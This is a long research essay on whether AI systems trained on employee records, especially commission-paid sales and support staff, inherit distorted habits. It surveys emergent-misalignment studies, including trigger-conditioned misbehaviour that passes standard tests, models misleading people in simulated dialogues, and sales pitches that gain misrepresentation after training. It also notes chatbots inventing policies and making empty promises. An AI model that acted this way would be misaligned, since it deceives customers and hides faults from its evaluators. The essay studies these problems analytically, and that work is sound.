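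Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) and trained a model on bad examples of each combination. Misbehaviour spread easily between topics within the same task and less easily between tasks, although advising and tutoring affected each other strongly. This pattern suggests that a clone of agents who mis-sell insurance would be more likely to give bad advice about mortgages than to write misleading summaries of its calls.

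The misalignment that spreads from flawed demonstrations can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

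The effect was larger with a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. GPT-4o again looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its responses were misaligned when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove this effect of code-related cues.

A model can learn to limit misalignment to prompts with a trigger even when its training data has no good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 paper, a Qwen model was trained only on bad medical answers to prompts containing a trigger. It was misaligned in 22.8% of answers with the trigger and in none without it. When half the training data was benign, the rates were 19.2% and 0.5%.

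These results suggest that a clone might learn when to misbehave as well as how. If staff mis-sell mainly near a deadline, the clone might pass every test that doesn't mention one. It could also behave worse than the staff near a deadline, since the models in these experiments did more extreme things than their training data contained. However, the cues in the experiments were much more reliable than those at a sales desk. Every fish recipe was poisonous, whereas staff also sell honestly at the end of the month.

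Broad misalignment may be less durable than the narrow bad behaviour a model was trained on. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) blended the weights of misaligned models with those of a harmlessly trained one. As the harmless model's share grew, the broad misalignment faded first. A company that merged a bad clone with a harmless model could therefore remove the alarming answers and still have a chatbot that mis-sold insurance.

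### Why a narrow fault spreads

One explanation is that the model works out what kind of speaker would produce its training examples. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model sometimes infers the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and uses them to predict what comes next.

Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, a third believe another, and the rest believe both. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but setting its internal state to the average for the first kind of author made it write that author's claims 89% of the time.

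For fine-tuning, a simplified version of the idea compares a speaker with bad intentions to an ordinary one:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{ordinary})} \prod_{i} \frac{P(a_i \mid s_i, \text{bad})}{P(a_i \mid s_i, \text{ordinary})}.$$

Someone who slips a security hole into code without a warning is probably not an ordinary helpful programmer, so each such example raises the odds that the speaker is bad. If the user asked for the hole as teaching material, a helpful programmer would also supply it, so the example barely changes those odds. This fits the security-course result. It would also explain why the bad behavior spreads beyond code, since a model that has shifted towards imitating a bad speaker would imitate the same character on every topic.

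*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends the rival explanation that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model's answers can become less safe without it learning anything about the speaker.

The two accounts make different predictions about a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. The erosion of safety training can't explain this result, because the model had no such training.

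Losing safety training may still be enough to cause broader misalignment in some cases. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in a narrow area, such as cybersecurity, and found that misalignment could spread beyond that area. But the result doesn't rule out the other account, since readiness to help with an attack may also suggest a certain kind of speaker.

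Evidence from inside the models mostly favours the speaker account. Wang and colleagues found a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This worked even when they used activity from the model before instruction training, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on safety training.

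Nadaf had a model read identical replies after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that difference during training on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the reckless character from the effect of the bad habit. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the security-course result with fine-tuned models. Those trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. All these measurements come from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

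*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) raises another difficulty for the speaker account. It first trained a model on documents meant to change its association between reward hacking and misalignment. If the model infers a bad speaker because it has learned that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, the documents should have limited the spread of misalignment. Instead, misalignment scores were higher than without them. Perhaps the documents changed what the model could say about cheating but not the associations it relied on. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of the spread unresolved, and both explanations could be partly right.

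### What changes with real staff records

The synthetic datasets make a bad speaker easy to infer because every bad example supports the same conclusion. Staff records provide much weaker evidence. In the American fundraising experiment, callers on flat pay pressed a reluctant donor in 1.46% of calls, and those on commission did so in about 3.5%. A call with such pressure multiplies the odds that the caller was on commission by 2.4, while a call without it multiplies them by 0.98. Thousands of calls could still reveal that many callers were on commission, but that would be weak evidence of a malicious speaker, since an enthusiastic and otherwise decent fundraiser might also press a donor.

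Some distorted decisions would be even less revealing, such as recommending a longer policy than the customer needs or keeping a caller on the line to avoid a transfer penalty. A clone could learn to make these decisions as often as the people it imitates, but no single transcript would suggest a bad character.

The closest test with human data found very little spread of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that included wrong maths answers written by people and insecure functions from real software. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but most of these had also become incoherent. After those models were excluded, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and the feature linked to bad characters was hardly active. Wang and colleagues don't rule out a real effect from more clearly malicious human data. Most of the people who produced this data had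 presumably made honest mistakes, whereas some salespeople knowingly sell unsuitable products.

Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data spread across four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the subjects' separate effects would explain. A commission that distorted a sales desk's advice on every product might therefore affect a clone more than if it distorted the same number of conversations about a single product.

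### An experiment with two pay schemes

None of these experiments trained a model on records from workers whose pay was known, so they can't show what commission adds. A direct test would randomly assign staff to flat pay or commission after they had accepted the job, so that the pay scheme could not affect who applied. Both groups would sell the same products to randomly assigned customers, but at separate sites. The researchers would then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each group's conversations.

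The recordings from the American fundraising experiment already come close, but they captured only the caller's side of each conversation. The experiment also had just 30 callers, and those who were paid differently could overhear each other.

With so few people, one unusually pushy caller could account for much of the difference between two clones. Training several clones per group, each leaving out different workers, would be safer. Conversation length could also affect the comparison. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 good examples could undo misalignment and that further bad training then had less effect on the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. Commission may itself shorten calls, so the researchers could train one pair of clones on conversations of matched length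 and another on the conversations as they were.

The tests would use simulated customers with known needs and prompts that do not mention pay or a target. Comparing the trained model only with the original would not be enough, because models mislead people even without such training. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did so in about 26% of turns in simulated dialogues, even when their instructions seemed harmless. In one task, the model had to persuade a buyer to view a house. The paper's measure compares the buyer's beliefs after each remark with the truth about the house, so it can detect misleading omissions as well as false statements.

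If $p$ is the rate of unsuitable sales in comparable situations, the share of the pay effect that passes to the clones is

$$T = \frac{p^{\text{clone}}_{\text{commission}} - p^{\text{clone}}_{\text{flat}}}{p^{\text{staff}}_{\text{commission}} - p^{\text{staff}}_{\text{flat}}}.$$

Suppose staff make unsuitable sales in 12% of calls when they are paid commission and 4% when they are on flat pay, and the clones trained on those calls do so in 10% and 5%, respectively. Then $T$ is $5/8$, so about 63% of the effect of commission passed to the clones.

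A positive $T$ on familiar products would show only that the clones copied distorted actions. A second round of tests could add dates and targets to the prompts to see whether the commission clone had also learned when to pressure customers. A third round could use products and tasks that the staff never handled. If fine-tuning only weakens safety training, both clones should get worse on these by about the same amount. If the model infers what kind of person was speaking, the commission clone should get worse by more. Even this larger decline would not establish that the clone aims to sell. That would require the earlier test with customers on whom the usual sales lines are bound to fail.

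## Workplace AI systems built from employee records

Companies already build AI systems from the records of employees who earn bonuses, but not to study what the systems inherit. The best-documented case is an assistant that suggests replies for customer-support agents to send. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied its introduction at a large American software company, using 3 million chats by 5,172 agents. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses.

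### How the assistant learned

A separate AI company built the assistant by fine-tuning a GPT model on past conversations between agents and customers. The conversations had labels for whether the agent solved the problem, how long the chat took and whether the employer considered the agent a top performer, among other things. The company aimed to find patterns that predict quick, successful chats, so its method went beyond plain behavioral cloning, which weights every recorded reply equally. It then trained the model further to favour replies that showed empathy, offered suitable technical documentation and avoided unprofessional language.

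The agents typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, usually chats per hour and the share of chats resolved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

The training labels and the bonuses therefore depended on some of the same measures. If an agent found a way to finish chats quickly and have them counted as resolved without solving the problem, the agent would earn more money and the transcripts would get good labels. The top-performer label might not screen out these transcripts, because agents can reach the top of a ranking by exploiting the measures behind it.

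The later training favoured empathy and documentation, which the usual bonuses did not cover. It could have corrected a curt manner, but a friendly reply with a helpful link can still leave a problem unsolved.

The assistant could also have learned to give bad advice for reasons unrelated to pay. In one example, it had learned that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" are associated with good outcomes. Agents may write this mostly when they recognise an easy problem. In that case the phrase predicts success without causing it, and the assistant might suggest it to an agent who doesn't know what is wrong.

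### What changed when agents used it

Agents gained access at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's results changed with the results of colleagues who did not have the assistant at the time. Their main estimates were:

| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
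| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80% | −0.12 points |

The satisfaction score is a net recommendation score like the Dutch phone company's, and the change in it is too small to matter. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small pilot with random assignment gave similar results for speed and again found no average change in satisfaction. (The researchers could identify only the 22 agents who received the assistant in that pilot, not the original control group.)

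The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. The most skilled agents' resolution rates and customer satisfaction scores fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents, or tempted them to take the quicker option instead of working out their own replies.

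Some of that decline could be regression to the mean. The skill ranking used recent resolution rates and satisfaction scores, so the top group would include some agents who had recently been lucky. The researchers checked for this in the number of issues resolved per hour and found no strong evidence of it. Quality also fell slightly among the agents with the longest service, which is stronger evidence against this explanation because they were not selected for recent performance.

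### Good practice, or a faithful copy of the old habits?

The results are consistent with a benign explanation, that the assistant spread good practice. These chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time on diagnosis. The best agents often asked more questions before settling on a cause, which took longer at first but kept them from working on the wrong problem. Solving the problem properly therefore helped agents earn their bonuses, as in the version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where doing one task makes the other easier.

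Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, and customer satisfaction scores rose for the newest agents. Customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. These findings also suggest that the best agents didn't get their results through tricks at the customer's expense. If they had, satisfaction should have fallen as their colleagues picked up the same tricks.

But the study did not test for inherited distortion, and its main comparison could easily have missed it. Agents with and without the assistant worked under the same kind of bonus. Suppose agents were ending 5% of chats too early, and the assistant learned to suggest ending chats early in the same 5% of cases. Agents who followed its suggestions would end chats too early as often as before, so the averages would not change. An unchanged satisfaction score is therefore consistent with a clone that copied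 a bad habit perfectly and with one that had no bad habit to copy.

The analysis used monthly figures for each agent, so it also couldn't detect a rush near the end of a month. It adjusted for the calendar month, partly to remove the influence of events such as the end of a business quarter. This adjustment makes sense for measuring the assistant's average effect, but it removes the kind of pattern that would suggest agents were responding to a target.

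Agents decided what to send, and followed 38% of suggestions on average, but they weren't an independent check on distortion. An agent with a bonus for chats per hour has a reason to accept a suggestion that closes the chat and ignore one that prolongs it. Current pay can therefore distort how people use an assistant even if its model learned from perfect records. This might partly explain the small decline among top agents, who followed suggestions more often over time.

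The agents also had little occasion to sell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one case, in which a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips. If the customer has the standard version of the software, the correct answer is to upgrade to the premium version. If agents earned commission on upgrades, some might recommend one before checking which version the customer had, and a model trained on their chats could do the same. The good results from technical support are therefore weak evidence of how well such a model would work in sales.

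During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before it arrived, so they had learned from it. If it had taught them a distorted habit, that habit could have persisted even in staff who never worked under the bonus that produced it, and it would also appear in their new transcripts. This matters for retraining because the developer used top agents' conversations for continued training, so later versions could learn from people who had partly learned from earlier ones.

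### Systems modelled on the best sellers

Sales departments have a stronger reason than support desks to copy their top performers, and news reports often cite Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers, as an example. Canadian HR Reporter's *Training AI on top performers creates ‘perverse incentive structure’* says the company trained an agent on its best salesperson, but fuller accounts describe something different.

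Ten people at Vercel used to sort the sales enquiries that came in through its website. The company shadowed the best performer and built an agent that researches each enquiry, judges whether it is promising and drafts an email for a person to approve. According to SaaStr's *Vercel took a 10 person SDR team down to 1*, an engineer watched her for days and noted every browser tab she opened, including LinkedIn, the customer's website and Vercel's sales records. The engineer turned these notes into fixed steps and got them working before adding any AI. For the next six weeks, the employee reviewed every result and sent back corrections.

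This is imitation, but according to these accounts it isn't behavioral cloning, because nobody trained a model to predict her recorded actions. The review period resembles DAgger, and here too the corrections can only be as good as the expert's aims.

Her idea of a promising customer could still introduce a distortion. *Build an AI Agent That Replaces 90% of Your Sales Team*, a guide by the consultancy Tenex, reports that the top performers used unwritten criteria that had almost nothing to do with the official ones. Those criteria might reflect good judgement, or they might reflect which customers are easiest to count towards a quota. In the second case, the agent would go on neglecting the other customers after the quota had gone. This is easier to find in an explicit workflow than in a cloned model. Vercel has published a template that shows the main steps, and a manager could read the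 company's own version and ask why each criterion is there.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) comes closer to training on behaviour with its sales agent, Jamie. BCG's Japjit Ghai has said that the agent learned from the best sellers' call transcripts. It also learned "not to replicate the worst seller experiences", as quoted in The Next Web's *BCG is training its AI sales agent on what not to do*. Jamie coaches people as well, and can send a seller a scorecard after a call.

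Ghai does not define the best and worst sellers, and the definition matters more when a company trains against bad examples than when it leaves them out. Suppose 30% of replies at a sales desk are pushy and 70% are honest. The company ranks sellers by sales, and the top half write 60% of the pushy replies and 40% of the honest ones. A clone of all the sellers would be pushy 30% of the time. A clone of the top half would be pushy about 39% of the time, since $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, and $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) \approx 0.39$.

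The company could instead score each reply $+1$ if it came from the better half and $-1$ if it came from the worse half, then apply the reward formula given earlier for training from human feedback. Pushy replies would score 0.2 on average and honest ones $-0.2$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of a pushy reply would grow by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.2} \approx 7.4$, and the model would be pushy 76% of the time, so a modest link between pushiness and sales rank would make a minority habit the usual one. If the company had ranked sellers by how well the product suited their customers, the same method could have nearly eliminated the habit. Ghai's remarks don't indicate which of these is closer to what BCG did.

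A sales team's approval of such a system doesn't show that it is good for customers either. Gordon (2026), in *Black Lake founder Yuxiang Zhou pitted an AI agent against his top*, describes a Shanghai company that gave its salespeople pins to record their conversations and fed the recordings to an AI coach. Seven of its ten most senior salespeople preferred the AI's advice to that of the company's most experienced sales leader. They were judging which advice would help them sell, and customers were not asked.

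The recordings have one advantage over what they replaced, a paragraph that salespeople wrote about their own day and that Zhou considered very subjective. A salesperson paid on results has reasons to embellish such a paragraph, much as the Chicago fundraisers reported calls they had never made.

### When the recording changes the work

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its American employees use their computers. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, so that AI agents can learn to do computer tasks more as people do. These records can be used directly for behavioral cloning, by training a model to predict an employee's next click from what is on the screen.

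Monitoring affects employees' incentives, so a recording programme can change the behaviour it is meant to capture. By June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against Meta's programme, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The company then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. This gave employees some privacy and some control over what entered the data. If people pause the recording when they take a shortcut or handle something awkward, the model's training data will underrepresent both.

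The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after sensitive staff data had become readable by anyone at the company. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) notes that accounts conflict on whether the recordings were ever used to train a model, so the case is evidence only about how companies collect demonstrations.

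Charlie Hannigan of the University of Southern California told Canadian HR Reporter that staff who know a recording may train their replacement also have a reason to work less well. Hannigan added that even top performers have weak spots, which an AI system could copy across thousands of cases before anyone notices. Holding back would be a new kind of incentive distortion, caused by building the clone rather than by a sales target. Nobody in these cases measured whether staff held back.

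Keeping the purpose secret from workers would remove that motive. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes textile workers in the Indian city of Karur who wear cameras while they sew and pack, so that robots can learn the work. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month, had worn a camera three times and learned why only from the reporter. Her recordings might be a more natural sample of the job than Meta's, but collecting them this way denied her any chance to object.

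### Empty promises and unhappy customers

Engineers who build support chatbots anecdotally describe habits that the bots seem to have inherited from human agents. The post on tianpan.co mentions bots that offer goodwill credits they have no authority to grant, or promise to "personally" sort something out by Friday. Human agents can make such promises because a supervisor or a ticket system helps them follow through.

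The post also connects the problem to Air Canada. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline to a fare policy that its chatbot had made up. The post treats this as typical of models trained on support transcripts, but it offers no evidence that Air Canada's chatbot was trained on them, and a language model can invent a plausible policy without having seen any of the company's transcripts.

Giving the chatbot the powers that the staff had is one way to find out whether pay lies behind such a habit. If the chatbot promises to pass a customer to a specialist team, connecting it to that team makes the promise true. But if it learned from staff who passed on difficult customers to protect their handle time, it would still pass customers on for no good reason, even with a working connection. Apologies are harder to classify. Agents may apologise too much because surveys reward it, or simply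 because they are polite.

A field experiment at Alibaba shows how much a company's judgment of such a system depends on which outcome it measures. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 support workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system that handled standard requests, and they took over when it failed. These requests made up less than 10% of all chats. The other workers handled every chat themselves.

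The system shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within seven days. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chats it handled. A company that measured only speed and repeat contacts would have considered the system a success.

Human supervision helped less when customers were already upset. Workers who took over after the monitoring software flagged a frustrated customer sent fewer messages and did less to find information and offer solutions. They did better when they took over because the AI system couldn't solve a problem or because they had decided to step in themselves.

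The experiment measured the effect of putting an AI system in front of customers under human supervision. Customers might have given low ratings for many reasons, including the system's limited ability to adapt to them, so the ratings are not good evidence that the system inherited the workers' behaviour. The workers did earn a piece rate multiplied by a quality bonus, and they followed scripted procedures, but the published description of the AI system does not present it as a clone of their chats.

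### What a company would have to disclose

None of these companies has published enough for an outsider to tell whether its system inherited a distortion. A satisfaction score for the finished product is not enough, for the same reasons as with the support assistant, and neither is a general statement that the model learned from top performers.

To tell whether a model learned a habit from staff, an auditor would need to see how it behaved at each stage of training. Suppose two companies' chatbots both end 7% of test chats without checking that the fix worked, and the staff of both companies did so in 8% of similar chats. At the first company, the model's rate was 2% before it learned from staff, 8% afterwards and 7% after the final training. At the second, the rates were 2%, 3% and 7%. Only the first model got most of its habit from the staff. The second acquired most of it later, perhaps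 because the final training rewarded short chats. For this comparison, a company has to keep the earlier versions and run the same tests on all of them. It also has to disclose the instructions it gives the finished product, since telling it to keep chats short could produce the same behaviour without any training.

Measuring the staff's 8% also requires people to read a sample of the original transcripts and code what happened in each situation, as the transcribers did for the American fundraisers.

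To connect the habit to pay, an auditor needs information that seldom comes with training data. The company would have to state which bonuses and targets applied to which records, including the thresholds and when they changed. If the bonus for short chats ended in July, an auditor could compare a clone of the June records with a clone of the August ones. Many companies also use outside contractors, as the American software company did. If the contractors pay their workers differently, their records offer another comparison, although differences in workforce and management would make it less clear. Pay schemes can be commercially sensitive, but a company could show them to an auditor in confidence.

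A company should be equally open about how it selected the examples. It should disclose how it decided that a chat was resolved or a seller was good, who entered that judgement, and whether the same measure affected anyone's bonus. It should also report how many records it left out and why, and any periods when employees could switch the recording off.

When an AI assistant suggests replies for human agents to send, the company would need to store each suggestion alongside the message the agent actually sent. If the model keeps proposing honest replies and agents keep replacing them with pushy ones, the distortion comes from how agents are paid now. If the model proposes the pushy replies, they may come from how agents were paid several years ago. A transcript that shows only the final message hides this difference, and the next model will learn from both kinds of pushy reply as if a person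 had written them.

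## Choosing demonstrators by recorded performance

A company that knows its records mix good and bad work may train only on the best of them. In filtered cloning, the developer scores each demonstration or worker, keeps the highest-scoring share, and runs ordinary behavioral cloning on those records. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses a version that keeps the top $k$ per cent of recorded attempts, ranked by total reward, and explains how this can beat plain cloning when many attempts are poor. The reward in that setting defines success, whereas a call centre usually has only a proxy metric, such as sales.

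Let $q$ be the share of records that show some habit, such as selling an unsuitable product. Among the records that pass the filter, the share is

$$q_{\text{kept}} = q \times \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{habit})}{P(\text{kept})}.$$

Filtering makes the habit rarer if records that show it pass less often than the average record, and more common if they pass more often. A sales ranking might separate skilled agents from incompetent ones quite well and still favour agents who mis-sell. A filter that keeps a fifth of the records can make a habit at most five times as common, which happens if every record that shows it passes.

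### The top twenty sellers

Suppose a sales desk has 100 staff. Eighty make 10 sales each, all suitable. The other twenty make 20 each, half of them unsuitable. In total, 200 of the 1,200 sales, or 17%, are unsuitable.

If the company trains only on its top twenty sellers, it keeps 400 sales, including all 200 unsuitable ones, so the unsuitable share rises to 50%. This is the worst result the formula allows for a filter that keeps a third of the sales.

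The suitability rate separates the groups, at 100% for the careful sellers and 50% for the others, whereas everyone ties at 10 when only suitable sales are counted. If a company kept only the eighty careful sellers' records, its data would contain no unsuitable sales. Bonuses and satisfaction surveys would be riskier substitutes, given that Lloyds TSB paid bonuses to advisers whose checked sales had failed and some Wells Fargo staff kept customers from receiving surveys.

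The suitability rate has a weakness too, because it doesn't count missed sales. An agent who makes one suitable sale and turns away nine customers who needed the product scores 100%.

Filtering by call can produce a clone that gives bad advice even if every agent is honest. Suppose 100 customers call, 40 of them need the product, and the agents sell it to those 40 and advise the other 60 against it. If the company keeps only calls that ended in a sale, the training data contains no example of an agent advising against a purchase. If nothing in the conversation reveals whether a customer needs the product, the best-fitting clone recommends it to everyone, and 60% of its recommendations are wrong. If the conversation does reveal this, the clone has to extrapolate from customers who need the product to those who don't. Filtering by worker avoids this problem because it keeps all the chosen workers'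 calls, including those without a sale.

### The price of throwing records away

Filtering demonstrations by score has a drawback even when the score is accurate, because it leaves the model less to learn from. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) tried filtering on real robots. On its hardest task, picking up an object and placing it, a model trained to imitate the best half of the attempts scored 0.723, while one trained on all of them scored 0.818. Filtering also lowered the scores on the three easier tasks, but on all four tasks the differences were small compared with the spread of the results.

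Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count more. Training maximises $\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of record $i$. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the weight is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action was than the usual one in that situation. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared weighting with keeping only the top 10% of attempts, and found that weighting gave more stable results because it didn't discard the other 90%.

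If the score is wrong, weighting by it reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the company in the example weights each sale by the seller's total. The careful sellers' 800 sales get a weight of 10 each and the top sellers' 400 get 20 each, so each group has a total weight of 8,000. Unsuitable sales then make up 4,000 of the 16,000, or 25%, compared with 50% among the top sellers' sales alone and 17% in the unweighted data.

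### When the score becomes the goal

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training on filtered data is closely related to training for reward. To see why, let $\tau$ be a whole conversation, $\pi_0$ the policy behind the records, and $R(\tau)$ equal to 1 if the conversation passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't. The model's chance of producing a conversation that passes is

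$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right) R(\tau)\right],$$

because $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$. The only part of the right-hand side that training can change is the average of $R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$, which is the log-likelihood of the records that passed. Fitting those records therefore raises a lower bound on the model's pass rate. A developer who filters by sales is doing a mild form of reinforcement learning for sales, even if the training code never mentions a reward.

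Plain cloning gives the model little information about which actions lead to a sale. Filtering by sales adds some, so a filtered clone could more plausibly acquire the aim of selling, though the derivation doesn't show that it would. The bound also loosens as the model moves away from the recorded behaviour, which limits how much one round of filtering can achieve. Qin and Springenberg propose a reweighted version with a tighter bound. If the score were sales, their version would make the model pursue sales more effectively.

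Published telesales systems choose their examples by sales performance. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) sorted about 1,000 calls by whether the agent was a top or an average performer. They analysed about 40 high-performing calls to draft the AI agent's role, then about 40 per topic to collect product facts and persuasive techniques. They put most of this material into a long prompt and did only light fine-tuning, so the system is not strictly a behavioral clone.

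The company's sales trainers helped write the 22 criteria for testing it. The criteria reward tailoring the pitch to the customer's needs, but none of their five categories covers whether the customer should buy at all. The first version gave way to customers too often, so the developers toned down the instruction to be polite and made booking an installation the explicit goal. These changes, together with some fine-tuning, raised the scores for sales drive and handling objections by roughly 20%. The developers did consider the customer's side, since the prompt forbade invented offers and warned against pushiness.

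In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) built a library of scripts from past telemarketing dialogues with high conversion rates. GPT-4 extracted persuasive lines, which the system grouped by similarity and turned into templates for the model to use during a call. This doesn't seem to have made the model less honest. GPT-4 scored it 7.6 out of 10 for avoiding false promises and misleading content, averaged over six sales skills, compared with 6.9 for the original model. But the new system was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scripts. An accurate sales pitch can also still be for a product that doesn't suit the customer.

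They also argue that fine-tuning on noisy sales dialogues teaches a model the data's flaws and makes them hard to unlearn. Reinforcement learning produced an average quality score of 6.49 when it started from the original model and 5.77 when it started from the fine-tuned one. Even without fine-tuning, distorted replies in the records could still have shaped the result, because the reward depended partly on how closely the model's reply resembled the recorded one.

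In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) replaced salespeople's decisions about when to quit instead of selecting among them. Using 11,627 sales calls from a European telecommunications firm, they worked out in hindsight when each salesperson should have given up, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make that decision from the transcript so far. They counted the profit from a sale as a gain, and what the salesperson could have earned on another call as the cost of waiting. When allowed to quit after 60 or 90 seconds, the model kept 130 of the 132 sales in the test calls and cut total call time by 36%.

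This corrects a weakness in the staff, who often waited for the customer to say "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"). But the score doesn't measure the customer's interests. An unsuitable sale counts as much as a suitable one with the same profit, and a customer who asks careful questions and then declines counts only as a cost. Using such a score can therefore remove mistakes that lose the company money but leave those that harm customers.

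### Training on the pitches that buyers preferred

The closest experiment on how this kind of selection affects honesty is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty buyers with different personas, who chose between the two pitches in each pair. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model only on the pitches that the majority chose, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the buyers' comments.

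GPT-4o then compared pitches for another 1,024 products with the original descriptions and flagged misrepresentation. The "sales gain" below is the share of contests the trained model won against the original model, minus 50%.

| Model and method | Sales gain (points) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
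| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures seem to come from different methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama gained 6.3 points and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, Llama gained 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%.

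The relative rises also make small changes look large. Qwen's 57% rise is about five more misleading pitches out of 1,024, and Llama's 5.7% rise is about one. Each rate is an average of three rounds of checking. Llama's 14% rise after text feedback comes entirely from one round, in which its rate went from 1.76% before training to 2.73%. In the other two rounds, the rate was 2.54% both before and after. The check may also be wrong about as often as the models mislead. It agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 examples, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%.

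El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers defined by age, income and other demographic details. Misrepresentation again rose for both models under both methods, most clearly for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%. Because the rises were consistent, a small real effect is plausible. It's less clear that the buyers' preferences caused it, since Qwen had the largest relative rise with the first set of buyers but its sales barely rose. In a social-media version of the experiment, Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

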